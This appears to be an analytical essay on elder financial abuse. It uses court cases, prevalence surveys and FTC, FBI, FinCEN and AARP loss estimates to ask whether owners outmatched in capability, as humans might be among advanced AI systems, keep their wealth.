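# Elder Financial Abuse as Evidence on Whether Cognitively Weaker Owners Keep Their Wealth

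## What elder financial abuse is and what it can test

Elder financial abuse, or elder financial exploitation, is the illegal or improper use of an older person's money or other assets. Abusers include relatives, carers, advisers, neighbours and professional criminals. Their methods range from theft to sales and gifts that the owner signs willingly. Many older people hold substantial wealth while their ability to manage and defend it is falling, so banks, courts and social services have to deal with the problem.

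The High Court case *Moursi v Doherty* (2019) concerns a loss that involved no forgery. In February 2012 Ann Gurney, a 78-year-old widow in Essex, sold her house, worth £275,000, to William Doherty for £70,000, keeping the right to live there until she died. Doherty was a gardener and landscaper, more than forty years younger, who had laid a patio and mended a fence for her. Five months before the sale, her doctor had written that she appeared to be in a sound state of mind. The same solicitors' firm represented both sides, and its senior partner, who acted for Doherty, later wrote that Mrs Gurney had acted entirely of her own free will. A psychiatrist told the court that she was probably already developing dementia, but could not say that she had lacked the capacity to sell. About £165,000 in cash also left her hands between late 2010 and the end of 2013, when she had about £550. It is unclear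 where it all went, but Doherty argued that she had fallen for various scams.

Mrs Gurney died in March 2017. Her daughter sued, and in April 2019 the court set the sale aside, finding that Doherty had no realistic defence even if his version of the disputed facts was true. The ruling came seven years after the sale and two years after Mrs Gurney's death.

Cases like this bear on an argument about artificial intelligence. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 Overcoming Bias post, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among machines vastly more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. In his comparison, the newcomer has few skills to sell but can live comfortably on existing wealth if the inhabitants respect property rights. The writer Guive Assadi, in an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, also pictures humans living off their property among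 AI systems, though he does not want to rely too much on the analogy with retirees. Nobody disputed Mrs Gurney's title to her house, but she lost the house by exercising her rights as its owner. Her case raises the question of whether secure title protects owners when the other party is more capable in every dealing.

### Theft, scams and disputed definitions

The National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA), an American resource centre, acknowledges that researchers have no universally accepted definition of elder abuse. Its *Definitions, Types of Elder Mistreatment, Related Harms, and Prevalence* defines financial abuse as the illegal or improper use of an elder's funds, property or assets. Examples include stealing money, deceiving someone into signing a contract or a will, and misusing a power of attorney. The word "improper" matters because a definition that covered only crimes could leave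 out the sale of a property for too little money. The lawyer whom Mrs Gurney's daughter consulted, writing in the wealth managers' trade publication WealthBriefing, put the loss at some £500,000 in property and cash, and noted that no law forbids people to sell their property too cheaply or to give large sums to visiting workmen.

FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, divides exploitation into elder scams and elder theft. In an elder scam, the money goes to a stranger or impostor who promises a benefit or invents a threat. Elder theft is exploitation by someone the victim knows and usually trusts, such as a relative, caregiver or adviser. The division is less clear in practice. Doherty said that he had first met Mrs Gurney years before, when both were walking their dogs, but she hired him after receiving an advertising leaflet. By the summer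 of 2011 she was calling his mobile phone 282 times in three months. If he had disappeared with a deposit in the first week, the case would look like a scam, but by the time she sold him the house, he was someone she trusted, as in elder theft.

Official definitions of elder abuse differ on age. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts anyone aged 60 or over as an older adult. The Department of Justice Canada's *Legal Definitions of Elder Abuse and Neglect* lists different thresholds for American states: 65 in California and Florida, and 60 in Illinois, New York and Massachusetts. Arizona has no specific elder abuse statute and instead protects "vulnerable adults", meaning adults who have a physical or mental incapacity or whose advanced age amounts to an impairment. Arizona's definition is more relevant to whether cognitively weaker owners keep their wealth, because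 an age threshold also includes many people in their sixties who manage their money well.

The harder disagreement is over whether the abuser must be someone the older person trusts. An earlier CDC page, *Elder Abuse*, limited financial abuse to acts "by a caregiver or other person in a trusting relationship", which excludes strangers and therefore most scams. The CDC's later page, *Preventing Elder Abuse*, has no such condition in its definition of financial abuse. The World Health Organization still requires a relationship with an expectation of trust, and the US National Research Council requires a caregiver or someone else in a position of trust. The American Elder Justice Act, as published on the federal site GovInfo, covers the improper act of any individual, "including a caregiver or fiduciary" (a fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first).

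The NCEA is not entirely consistent about whether abuse includes acts by strangers. It contrasts scams, typically by strangers, with financial abuse by trusted others, but its *Identify Abuse* says that strangers can also cause maltreatment. The wide definition is better for testing whether title protects its holder, since an owner can lose a house or a pension to a stranger or to someone they trust. The Elder Justice Act is also useful because it counts depriving an elder of "rightful access to, or use of" assets as exploitation, so an owner can be a victim while the assets remain in the owner's name.

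### Title, control and consent

Legal title is the law's recognition that a person owns an asset. Mrs Gurney bought her house for £238,500 in 2006 and held title to it until the sale to Doherty. Her right to stay there for life had some value, but even with that right attached, the court's valuer put the house at £191,500, nearly three times what Doherty paid.

Effective control is the practical power to decide what happens to an asset, whoever holds title. Jeanne MacDougall, the widow of a London property developer, developed Alzheimer's disease and died in 2020 at the age of 91. When one of her rental houses was sold, the proceeds went into her own bank account and belonged to her, but her daughter and son-in-law decided how to spend them. In *Gary Alexander MacDougall v Lloyd Philip Thomas & Ors* (2026), a High Court judge found that the couple had treated her accounts and assets "as if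 they were their own". The spending ran from 2012 to 2020 and included cars, holidays and two weddings, and the judge understood the total to be more than £1 million. The couple had looked after Mrs MacDougall in their home for years, where the judge found that she lived very happily, and they stood to inherit nearly everything she had. Their barrister argued that she could afford the gifts and would have wanted to make them, but the judge ordered the couple to account for the money.

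Their authority came from a power of attorney, a document in which an owner authorises another person to deal with the owner's money or property. A lasting power of attorney, the English form used in this case, can remain in force after the owner loses the ability to decide. The court treated the couple's 2017 sale of the rental house for £900,000, its full market price, as a legitimate use of the power, and their later misuse of the proceeds as a separate wrong. It found that the son-in-law had breached his duty a year earlier by using the same power to lease a flat worth £545,000 to his own daughter for £400,000.

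Mental capacity is the level of understanding the law requires for a person to make a valid decision, such as a gift, contract or will. Hull & Hull's *Attorney for Property and Personal Care of an Incapacitated Makes Claim* (2025) describes an Ontario case in which a court found that Yvette Poirier had been unable to make a valid transfer of property in 2016 because of significant dementia, and restored her earlier interest. Courts judge capacity separately for each decision. Mrs MacDougall had the capacity to make the will she signed in 2011 but not to give away a house in 2015, when her illness had advanced.

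Undue influence is pressure or abuse of trust that replaces the owner's free choice, and a court can set a transaction aside because of it even if the owner had capacity. The Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) is a clear example. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher of 73 who lived alone and could no longer get about without help, gave £297,005 to Susan Osborn, a neighbour who shopped and cooked for him. The gift was almost 92% of his liquid assets. The trial judge found that he understood he was making a gift, intended it, and had raised the idea himself more than once over nearly a year. But nobody told him how much the investments that funded the gift were worth, or that cashing them in would bring a tax bill of nearly £50,000, when he had about £27,000 in cash left to pay it.

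The appeal judges set the gift aside. English law presumes undue influence when one person has placed trust and confidence in another and a transaction between them is large or odd enough to call for an explanation. The recipient must then prove that the owner acted after full, free and informed thought, usually by showing that the owner had independent advice. Mrs Osborn had no evidence of such advice. One of the judges, quoting a legal textbook, said the problem in such a case is "not lack of understanding but lack of independence".

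This presumption is the legal idea here that comes closest to the situation of an owner who is sane and competent but outmatched. It puts the burden of proof on the stronger party because, as the judges in an older case explained, this kind of influence is often impossible to prove from outside. But somebody has to bring the case, and in all three English disputes a relative did so only after the owner had died.

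### What each kind of evidence can show

Judgments like these describe in detail how property left an owner, drawing on documents and witnesses from both sides. They cannot show how often this happens, because a dispute reaches judgment only if someone has the money and motive to pursue it, and owners who keep everything do not appear in such cases. Estimating the rate requires other kinds of evidence.

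| Kind of evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Surveys of older people | How many say that someone has exploited them, including those who never told an authority |
| Complaints and bank reports | Which cases somebody noticed, and the sums involved |
| Loss estimates | The rough size of the total, after corrections for what goes unreported |
| Court judgments | How a particular asset left a particular owner |
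| Cohort studies, which follow the same people for years | Whether weaker cognition comes before the loss |
| Controlled experiments | Whether changing one condition changes what people agree to |
| Evaluations of safeguards | Whether a protective measure prevents or reverses losses |

Figures on who takes older people's money are easy to misread because they measure different things. FinCEN identified scams in about 80% of the bank reports on elder exploitation that it analysed, which suggests that strangers are the main danger. AARP, the American membership organisation for older people, and the research centre NORC at the University of Chicago estimated that about 72% of the money lost goes to people the victim knows. The two figures do not conflict, because FinCEN's is a share of reports and AARP's is a share of dollars. Banks may well notice a large payment to an unknown account more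 easily than a son's use of his mother's card. AARP's researchers adjusted for underreporting according to the perpetrator's relationship to the victim, so their estimate depends partly on how good that adjustment is.

The reporting gap is the difference between the abuse that happens and the abuse that is reported to any authority. According to the NCEA, victims stay silent because they are ashamed or fear retaliation or the loss of their independence, and some cannot recognise what has happened to them. The last reason is a problem for research on cognition, because the cognitively weakest owners may be the least likely to appear in the data. The annual loss rate, which is the wealth a group loses to exploitation in a year divided by the wealth it holds, matters as much for the retiree argument. This rate can be low even when thousands of owners are ruined, if millions of others lose nothing.

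### Four candidate causes

Even if older owners do lose property more often than they should, that would not show that cognitive impairment is the cause. The NCEA lists cognitive impairment, dependence and social isolation among the risk factors for elder maltreatment of all kinds, without ranking them, and having money to take may also be a cause of financial exploitation. These causes have different implications for people living among far more capable AI systems. We assume that such people would own property and be weaker at reasoning than the AI systems, but they might or might not also be dependent or isolated.

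If weaker cognition causes the losses, they should follow a decline in memory or judgement even among owners who live independently and see plenty of other people. Mrs Gurney's case partly fits this pattern. She told her solicitors that financial problems had led her to sell, although she had substantial cash and had been living within her means.

An owner who relies on someone for meals or transport may find it hard to refuse that person anything, even with a clear mind. Mr Pritler is the better example of this. The trial judge thought that he kept enough of a formidable intellect to form his own judgments, though Mrs Osborn had reported some memory loss. If dependence explains the losses, they should be common among frail people who do well on cognitive tests, and the takers should often be their carers.

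An isolated owner has nobody to ask for a second opinion or to notice a strange transfer. Mr Pritler was a bachelor whose next of kin were cousins, so we cannot separate isolation from dependence in his case. Mrs MacDougall's case lets us separate them to some extent, because she lost control of her money while living with one branch of a large family and in contact with the other.

The last possibility is that thieves choose victims for their wealth. Losses would then rise with wealth at any age, and a measure of cognition would add little to predictions of losses once researchers had controlled for wealth. This is hard to settle from individual cases such as Doherty's. Before he met Mrs Gurney again, he and his brother had bought another woman's house for £49,000 when it was worth £375,000. His share of the proceeds from its sale paid for Mrs Gurney's house. Both women owned valuable homes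 and were probably in the early stages of dementia, so either fact could explain why he chose them.

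## Surveys: how many older people are exploited

Researchers telephone or visit a sample of older people and ask what has happened to them, to find cases that never reach a court or a bank report. *Responding to Older Adult Maltreatment* describes a New York State study in which only about one in 44 cases of financial exploitation had reached social services, the police or the courts.

*Elder abuse prevalence in community settings* (Yon, Mikton and colleagues, 2017) gives the broadest estimate. The team searched 14 databases for surveys that had asked people aged 60 or over about abuse in the past year, and found 52 usable studies from 28 countries. They estimated that 6.8% of older people living outside institutions had suffered financial abuse within the year. The 95% confidence interval for this average was 5.0% to 9.2%, though single surveys can fall well outside it. Rates of overall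 abuse tended to be lower in larger surveys and richer countries, so 6.8% may be somewhat high for a country like the United States.

Much of this research concerns relatives, carers and other people the victim trusted. *Prevalence of financial fraud and scams among older adults* (Burnes, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) estimated how common fraud by strangers is in the United States. It combined the twelve surveys, with 41,711 respondents in total, that had drawn a random sample from a state or the whole country and had questioned older people directly. The pooled rate was 5.4% a year, or about one person in 18, with an interval of 3.2% to 7.6%.

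In the National Elder Mistreatment Study, an American survey, 5.2% of respondents reported financial abuse by family members and 6.5% reported it by strangers, according to the NCEA. The share who reported either kind is between 6.5% and 11.7%, depending on how many people reported both. The NCEA does not say what period the questions covered, so these may not be annual rates.

### How the wording changes the answer

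Burnes and colleagues also found a higher rate of fraud in surveys that asked a series of questions describing specific events (7.1%) than in those that asked a single general question (3.6%). Someone who answers yes to a general question must already have decided that what happened was fraud. A widow who paid a fee to release a lottery prize that never came may blame bad luck or her own foolishness, but she can still say yes when an interviewer describes that event.

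This comparison used different surveys rather than giving similar people different versions of the same one, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But *Older adults increasingly targeted by fraud and scams* (McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, 2018) reports that higher-quality surveys also found a higher rate, 7.5%, which suggests that better methods find cases that weaker ones miss. A single general question could therefore produce about half the rate that specific questions would, and a twofold gap between two surveys may reflect only a difference in their questionnaires.

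The FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education organisation, points out that a survey's title, introduction and earlier questions may also affect the answers. The Stanford Center on Longevity (2016) adds that victims may not want to discuss something stigmatising with an interviewer.

A survey's definition of exploitation can matter even more. In 2017 the US Department of Justice asked about 51,200 adults detailed questions on seven types of fraud, including fake charities, prizes and debts, over the previous 12 months. Despite these detailed questions, the National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* (2024) gives a rate of only 1.33% for people aged 60 or over. The survey counted people as victims only if they had failed to get their money back, and it left identity theft to a separate survey. Among these victims, the median loss was only $200. The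 rate for people under 60 was 1.21%, and the difference was not statistically significant. On this evidence, being over 60 does not by itself make people much more likely to lose money to fraud, so there is good reason to look at cognition separately from age.

At the other extreme, 30% of Americans aged 50 to 80 said they had experienced fraud in the past two years, according to the National Poll on Healthy Aging's *Experiences with Scams Among Older Adults*. That is more than ten times the 12-month rate under the strict definition, and the longer recall period can explain only part of the difference.

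The Health and Retirement Study, which has followed a national sample of older Americans since 1992, has used both kinds of question. In 2016 it asked some respondents specific questions, and 8% reported at least one form of fraud in the previous five years, according to *Exploring the Prevalence, Risk Factors, and Financial Consequences of Fraud* (2018). A third said that someone had used, or tried to use, one of their accounts without permission. Counting attempts as well as losses would clearly raise the rate several times over.

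In other years the study asked only whether the respondent had been a victim of fraud in the past five years. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, found that the share answering yes rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. The question stayed the same, so its wording cannot explain the increase. But the researchers acknowledge that some people may have counted unsuccessful attempts, in which case more scam calls could raise the figure without any rise in losses.

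Reviewers often give the US rate as a range. Wei and Balser (2025), in *A Scoping Review: Financial Exploitation Among Older People Living With Dementia*, put it at 5% to 11%, citing four studies. One of the four used the Health and Retirement Study, which asks about the past five years, so the range mixes recall periods. Leguizamon and colleagues cite estimates of 5% to 17% in a given year.

Survey results in other countries vary just as much. In March 2025 National Seniors Australia (2025), an advocacy group, asked older Australians whether they had ever been the victim of online fraud or a scam in which they lost money or had their identity misused. Just over 30% of the 4,766 who answered said yes, but this is a lifetime figure. *Prevalence and risk factors of abuse against older adult women* (2026) reports that 29 of about 209 women sampled in eastern Andalusia, Spain (13.9%), had experienced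 economic abuse in the past 12 months. The sample is too small to give a precise rate.

Canadian data imply a much lower figure, roughly 1.3% a year. *Responding to Older Adult Maltreatment* reports that about a tenth of older Canadians experience abuse of some kind each year. In *Risk factors for elder abuse severity*, which draws on the Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging, 13.4% of 2,364 abuse victims had suffered financial abuse. The 1.3% estimate comes from multiplying these two rates, although the two sources may not define abuse in the same way.

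### The people the surveys leave out

Ten of the twelve surveys that Burnes and colleagues pooled included only cognitively intact people, according to the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal. So did a New York State survey of 4,156 people aged 60 or over, described in *Prevalence of and Risk Factors for Elder Abuse and Neglect* (2015). *Into the Light* (2016), the report of Canada's national survey, covers only people living in the community. These limits are practical, since a person with advanced dementia may be unable to consent to an interview or remember what happened. As a result, though, the best-known rates mostly describe owners whose cognition is sound.

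Surveys like these would probably have missed Mrs MacDougall because she had Alzheimer's disease. They would probably also have missed Mr Pritler, who might well have passed a screening test but had little reason to describe his gift as exploitation.

Community surveys also leave out care homes. The NCEA cites *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings* (Yon, Ramiro-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018), a review in which 13.8% of residents reported financial abuse, about twice the rate that Yon and colleagues found in the community. The review drew on only nine studies of abuse of any kind, so its figure is much less reliable than the community one.

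Researchers expect fraud to be much more common among people with cognitive impairment, according to *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, but direct evidence is thin. Wei and Balser searched for studies of financial exploitation that included people with dementia and found 21. Many of the percentages in these studies are shares of abuse victims, not of everyone with dementia. For example, *Elder Abuse and Dementia* (Rogers, Storey and Galloway, 2023) took 299 people with dementia from reports to a UK helpline and matched them with 299 people without it. Among these reports of abuse, financial exploitation was somewhat more common in the dementia cases (47%) than in the others (39%). Helpline reports cannot show how many people with dementia lose money, because they leave out people who suffer no abuse.

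Other studies in Wei and Balser's review questioned carers, patients or both, and the answers depended heavily on whom the researchers asked. In Norway, 3.9% of 549 carers admitted to financially abusing the person with dementia they looked after. Carers have reason to deny abuse and may not know what other people have taken. In Guangdong, China, researchers recruited older people through public hospitals, about four-fifths of them with dementia. Estimates of financial exploitation there ranged from 17.9% to 40.8%, depending on the definition and on who answered. Under the looser definition, the rate was 40.8% when the older people answered and 34.2% when their carers did. This suggests that at least some people with dementia can report exploitation, and that surveys lose information by excluding them all. But hospital patients are not typical of everyone with dementia, and the estimates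 are too far apart to establish the overall rate.

Abuse of all kinds also appears to be more common among people with dementia. *Understanding safeguarding for people living with dementia* (Lasrado and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of 27% to over 50% for this group, compared with the 15.7% that Yon and colleagues found among older people in general. *Prevalence of Elder Abuse and Neglect of Persons with Dementia* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) brings together 27 studies covering 11,246 pairs of carers and people with dementia. Studies of such pairs leave out people who have no carer, including those who live alone and may be easy targets for strangers. Methods for assessing mistreatment in people with cognitive impairment are also still unsettled. The NCEA's *Elder Abuse Annual Research Compilation* (2025) lists a new plan for a review of them, but not yet its results.

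There is more evidence on physical dependence, another possible cause of the losses. *Prevalence and Risk of Abuse among Community-Dwelling Older People with Functional Dependence* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 15 countries. Among people who needed help with basic tasks such as washing or dressing, 6.0% had suffered financial abuse in the past year, with a wide interval of 1.2% to 13.8%. That is no higher than the general rate that Yon and colleagues found. But in studies that compared dependent and independent people directly and adjusted for other differences, the dependent group had 1.75 times the odds of financial abuse, with an interval of 1.08 to 2.83. That increase would turn a 5% rate into about 8.4%. This comparison is more informative because both groups in each study answered the same questions.

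The result may not carry over to rich countries. For abuse of all kinds, the pooled odds ratio was 1.65 in middle-income countries but 1.03, or almost no difference, in the single study from a high-income country. That study also used different interview methods and less well-tested questions, so national income may not explain the gap. The reviewers also warn that cognitive impairment may contribute to both dependence and abuse. Their findings offer some evidence that dependence causes abuse, but do not show that it matters more than cognition.

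### From one year to twenty

Someone who retires at 65 may own property for another twenty years or more, so the risk over a whole retirement matters as well as the risk in one year. Suppose that everyone faces the 5.4% annual risk of fraud that Burnes and colleagues found, and that each year's risk is independent of the others. The chance of escaping fraud for twenty years is then 0.946^20, or about 33%, so about two owners in three would become victims at least once. With the Justice Department's stricter rate of 1.33%, the cumulative risk would be 23%.

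Now suppose that a tenth of owners face a 45% risk each year and everyone else a 1% risk. The average is still 5.4%. Over twenty years, almost everyone in the high-risk tenth is defrauded at least once, but only 18% of the others are, so the overall figure falls from 67% to 26%. In both cases, 1,000 owners would have a combined total of 1,080 years in which they were defrauded. When everyone faces the same risk, those years are spread over about 670 people, who average 1.6 each. When the risk is concentrated, the 100 high-risk owners average about nine each and account for five-sixths of the total.

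The available evidence suggests that exploitation is somewhat concentrated. If each person had a constant, independent 5.4% risk each year, 24% would become victims within five years, while the concentrated version would give 14%. The Health and Retirement Study's five-year figures were 8% in 2016 and 10.2% in 2022. The Canadian figures for all kinds of abuse show a similar gap. *Responding to Older Adult Maltreatment* gives a rate of about 10% a year and 45% at some point after age 65, but independent risks of 10% a year would pass 45% within six years. People may forget older incidents, which could explain part of both gaps.

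The Justice Department's survey also found that between 1% and 6% of fraud victims, depending on the type of fraud, had experienced the same type more than once in the year. These shares are small, but if the frauds had occurred at random, fewer than 1% of victims would have experienced a second one.

If risk is concentrated, a survey that leaves out impaired people could greatly understate the annual rate. Suppose half of the high-risk tenth had dementia and the survey excluded them. The measured annual rate would be 3.3% instead of 5.4%. Excluding the whole high-risk tenth would lower it to 1%.

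## Complaints, bank reports and loss estimates: how much is taken and by whom

Surveys are better at counting victims than at measuring their losses, so researchers measure losses using complaints, banks' reports of suspicious payments, and estimates that try to include unreported cases. Published annual totals for older Americans range from about $3 billion to $119.5 billion. These totals cover different years and kinds of loss, but most of the gap comes from a single assumption about how often people report large frauds.

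### What each total counts

The lowest figure comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, which keeps a database of complaints from the public, law enforcement agencies and some companies. According to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026), people aged 60 and over reported losing just over $3 billion to fraud in 2025, up from about $600 million in 2020. They filed 469,597 fraud reports, of which about 123,000 involved a loss. These figures undercount even the complaints older people made, because only about 46% of fraud reports included an age. The loss amounts are those given by the person complaining.

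The FBI runs a separate complaint centre for internet crime. People aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion to it in 2025, about 60% more than in 2024, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. AgriNews' *Senior News Line* (2026) puts the number of complaints at over 201,000 and the average loss at over $38,500. In the FTC's data, complaints that involved a loss averaged about $24,400. People who have lost a great deal may be more likely to go to the FBI, which would explain part of the difference. The same victim can complain to both agencies, so adding the two totals could count some losses twice.

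FinCEN's figure of $27 billion comes from 155,415 reports that banks and other financial firms filed between June 2022 and June 2023. It includes attempted as well as completed transactions, so a blocked $200,000 transfer adds $200,000 to the total even though the customer lost nothing. This overstates losses, but the figure also leaves out thefts that looked like normal spending.

AARP's estimate of $28.3 billion a year, published in 2023, is the only one of these totals designed to cover theft by relatives and carers as well as fraud by strangers, including unreported cases. FinCEN's figure is close to it only by coincidence, because FinCEN's is a sum of suspicious transactions rather than an estimate of actual losses.

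These sources can miss losses as large as Mrs Gurney's. If she had lived in the United States, the sale of her house would probably not have appeared in any of the first three totals, because she made no complaint and her bank would have seen £70,000 coming in. A careful bank might have reported her cash withdrawals. AARP's estimate would reflect her case only if its adjustment for unreported exploitation allowed enough for people like her.

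### How $3 billion becomes $119.5 billion

The FTC estimates that older Americans' actual losses to fraud in 2025 were between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, gives the lower figure as $13.5 billion, but Rijo and Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026) both give $13.3 billion. The discrepancy matters little because the upper figure is about nine times the lower one.

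The agency's previous annual report, FTC (2025), explains the method in full and applies it to 2024, and gets a range of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The calculation starts with the losses that people of all ages reported in 2024, which were $154 million in losses of under $1,000 each and $12.6 billion in larger ones. The agency divides each sum by the share of such losses that it thinks people report. If people report 2.0% of the small losses and 6.7% of the larger ones, the actual totals are $7.7 billion and about $188 billion. Together these make the high estimate for all ages, $195.9 billion.

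For its low estimate, the agency changes only one input by assuming that everyone who loses $10,000 or more reports the loss, so it does not adjust those losses for underreporting. This lowers the total for all ages to $31.3 billion.

The last step is to work out how much of this belongs to older people. Their share of reported losses rises with the size of the loss, and applying it to each group gives the following:

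| Size of each loss | Reported in 2024, all ages | Older people's share | Older people's losses if 6.7% of the largest are reported | Older people's losses if all of the largest are reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 22% | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 28% | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 43% | $75.7 billion | $5.1 billion |
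| Total | $12.7 billion | | $80.7 billion | $10.1 billion |

The high total differs slightly from the published $81.5 billion because the inputs are rounded. The first two rows contribute the same $5 billion to both estimates, so the estimates differ only in the third row, which is $5.1 billion in the low estimate and fifteen times that in the high one. The total would be about $15 billion if people reported half of the largest losses, and about $25 billion if they reported a quarter.

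The $5.1 billion is more than double the $2.4 billion that older people reported losing in 2024. The larger figure includes some FBI data and a share of the complaints that gave no age. The FTC assumes that, among losses of similar size, people who left out their age are as likely to be old as people who gave it.

The two reporting rates come from a study by the economist Devesh Raval, who used customer records from nine FTC cases against companies to check how many customers had complained. About 2.0% had complained in cases with an average loss below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with a higher average. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, but the high estimate applies the 6.7% rate to losses of that size, which make up 93% of the dollars reported. If people complain more often as losses grow, as the study suggests, the true rate for these losses is probably above 6.7%.

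It is also very unlikely to be 100%, given how many victims stay silent. The agency itself calls the low estimate "very conservative".

Survey results offer a rough check on the 2025 range. At the 5.4% annual fraud rate that Burnes and colleagues found, 4.3 million of the roughly 80 million Americans aged 60 or over would be victims each year. Losses of $119.5 billion, the top of the range, would average nearly $28,000 per victim, more than the $24,400 average among people who reported a loss to the FTC. The agency assumes that people with larger losses complain more often, so the average victim should have lost less than the average complainant. Fraud may have become more common since those surveys, but the top of the range still looks too high. At $13.3 billion, the bottom of the range, the average would be about $3,100, which is more plausible.

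The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates from FBI complaints that internet crime cost people of all ages $148.2 billion in 2025, just over seven times the losses they reported to the FBI. Applying the same multiple to the $7.7 billion that older people reported gives about $55 billion, although their reporting rate may differ from everyone else's. There is no reliable figure for how often large losses are reported, so the evidence supports nothing more precise than a total in the tens of billions of dollars.

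### Large losses and older victims

A small group of victims loses most of the money. Almazora (2026), in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*, reports that losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older people's loss reports in 2025 but 70% of the dollars. These 6,769 reports averaged about $310,000 each. The other 116,000 or so averaged less than $8,000, and the median across all the reports was about $900. Since people seem to report small losses less often than large ones, six-figure losses are probably an even smaller share of all frauds than of reported ones.

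Large cases also account for most of the recent growth in reported losses. According to the FTC, the number of older people reporting losses under $10,000 rose by 39% between 2020 and 2024, while the number reporting losses above $100,000 rose by 351%.

About one older American in 12,000 reported a six-figure loss to fraud in 2025. If victims report only 6.7% of such losses, the true rate would be about one in 800, and higher still after allowing for complaints that give no age. At one in 800 a year, about 2.5% of people would suffer a loss of this size over a twenty-year retirement. That is a serious risk, but the great majority would not lose this much to fraud.

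According to Almazora, after adjusting for population, people aged 60 and over were 14% less likely than those aged 18 to 59 to report losing money to fraud in 2025, but more than twice as likely to report losing over $100,000. About three-quarters of older people's fraud reports involved no loss. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses when they encounter fraud, or may be more willing to report failed attempts.

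Whether older people report losing money more often than younger people depends on the kind of fraud. In 2025 they were 324% more likely to report losing money to a fake technical-support service, and 112% more likely to report losing it to a prize or lottery scam. In 2024 they were much less likely to report losses from online shopping, job and investment scams. Investment scams still cost them more in total than any other kind, because those who fell for one often lost very large amounts.

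Wealth does not easily explain why the median reported loss was $2,000 among people aged 80 or over but $900 among everyone aged 60 or over, although wealthier people can lose more. Novak gives the baby boomers, then aged roughly 62 to 80, about 51% of American wealth, and the generation above them about 11%. The boomers outnumber that generation by between four and five to one, so average wealth per person is similar in the two groups.

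Weaker cognition could explain why the oldest victims have a higher median loss, but so could two features of the data. People over 80 report far more losses to scams that begin with a phone call, which have a higher median loss than those that begin on social media. Relatives, carers and other third parties also submitted about 16% of the 2024 reports for people aged 80 or over, compared with 4% for people in their sixties. The median loss in the third-party reports for the over-80s was $6,000. A relative is unlikely to report a $50 loss to a federal agency, so third-party reports tend to involve large losses.

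Losses have also risen quickly among younger people. The FTC told Congress that reported losses for all ages were more than $6 billion in 2021, and by 2025 they had reached about $16 billion. Older people's reported losses tripled over the same four years. Most of that increase is probably due to fraud getting worse generally rather than to any change in older people themselves.

### Strangers or people the victim knows

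FinCEN attributes 80% of reports to scams, and AARP attributes 72% of the dollars lost to people the victim knows. Both figures can be true, but only under fairly demanding conditions.

Suppose that there are 80 scam reports for every 20 reports of theft by someone the victim knows. For the 20 to account for 72% of the money, each must represent about ten times as many dollars as a scam report. Thefts by trusted people may be larger on average and may be less likely to come to a bank's attention, and these two differences together could produce the tenfold gap.

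Some evidence supports the first difference. *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2019), a US regulator's study of an earlier set of bank reports, found that the average loss was about $50,000 when the older person knew the suspect and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. This nearly threefold difference would explain only part of the tenfold gap. To explain the rest, the number of thefts banks miss for each one they catch would have to be about three and a half times as high for trusted people as for strangers. This is plausible, since thefts by relatives are harder for banks to spot.

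AARP's estimate that people the victim knows take 72% of the $28.3 billion lost each year is less reliable than it looks, because it leaves less than $8 billion for strangers. The FTC's data consist almost entirely of frauds by strangers and businesses, and even its low estimates are higher than that, at $10.1 billion for 2024 and $13.3 billion for 2025. Adding AARP's $20.4 billion for people the victim knows to the FTC's 2025 estimates puts those people's share of the total at 61% with the low estimate and 15% with the high one. On the FTC's 2024 figures, strangers took more than that $20.4 billion if victims reported less than about a third of losses above $10,000.

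Nobody can say with confidence whether strangers or relatives take more. Both take billions of dollars a year, so an owner who guarded against only one group would still be exposed to much of the danger.

### Relatives and carers

Adult children were the most frequent suspects in the bank reports that FinCEN classed as elder theft. Some of them take money that they expect to inherit anyway, as Mrs MacDougall's daughter and son-in-law did. The owner then no longer decides where the money goes, so it counts as a loss for the question of whether cognitively weaker owners keep their wealth, even if the parent can afford it and the family sees little harm.

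This also makes the size of family theft hard to estimate. A parent may pay for a child's car out of generosity, under pressure, or without understanding the payment, and the bank statement would look the same in each case. Counting every doubtful transfer as exploitation will make the estimate too high, while including only cases with a complaint will make it far too low.

Carers are even harder to profile. Many are also relatives, and AARP's figure for people the victim knows combines relatives, friends and carers. A carer who does the shopping has a good reason to use the older person's card, so banks have little chance of noticing misuse. In the Norwegian survey, 3.9% of carers admitted to financial abuse, but the survey does not show how much they took.

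### Strangers

Complaints give much more detail about strangers. In 2025 investment scams took $1.06 billion from older people who complained to the FTC, according to Almazora. Government impostors took $448 million, business impostors $422 million and romance scammers $384 million. Victims of investment scams often said someone had approached them on social media and then led them to a fake cryptocurrency trading platform.

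Impostors tend to rely on fear. A caller says that a criminal has got into the victim's account and that the savings must be moved somewhere safe at once. The victim then wires the money, mails cash or feeds it into a bitcoin machine. Some callers coach victims on what to tell bank staff, and may warn them not to speak to friends or family, according to Money Talks News. In effect, the scammer isolates the victim for a few hours, even if the victim has a close family. Victims telephoned by FTC staff said that threats of legal action had made them act before they could think or consult anyone.

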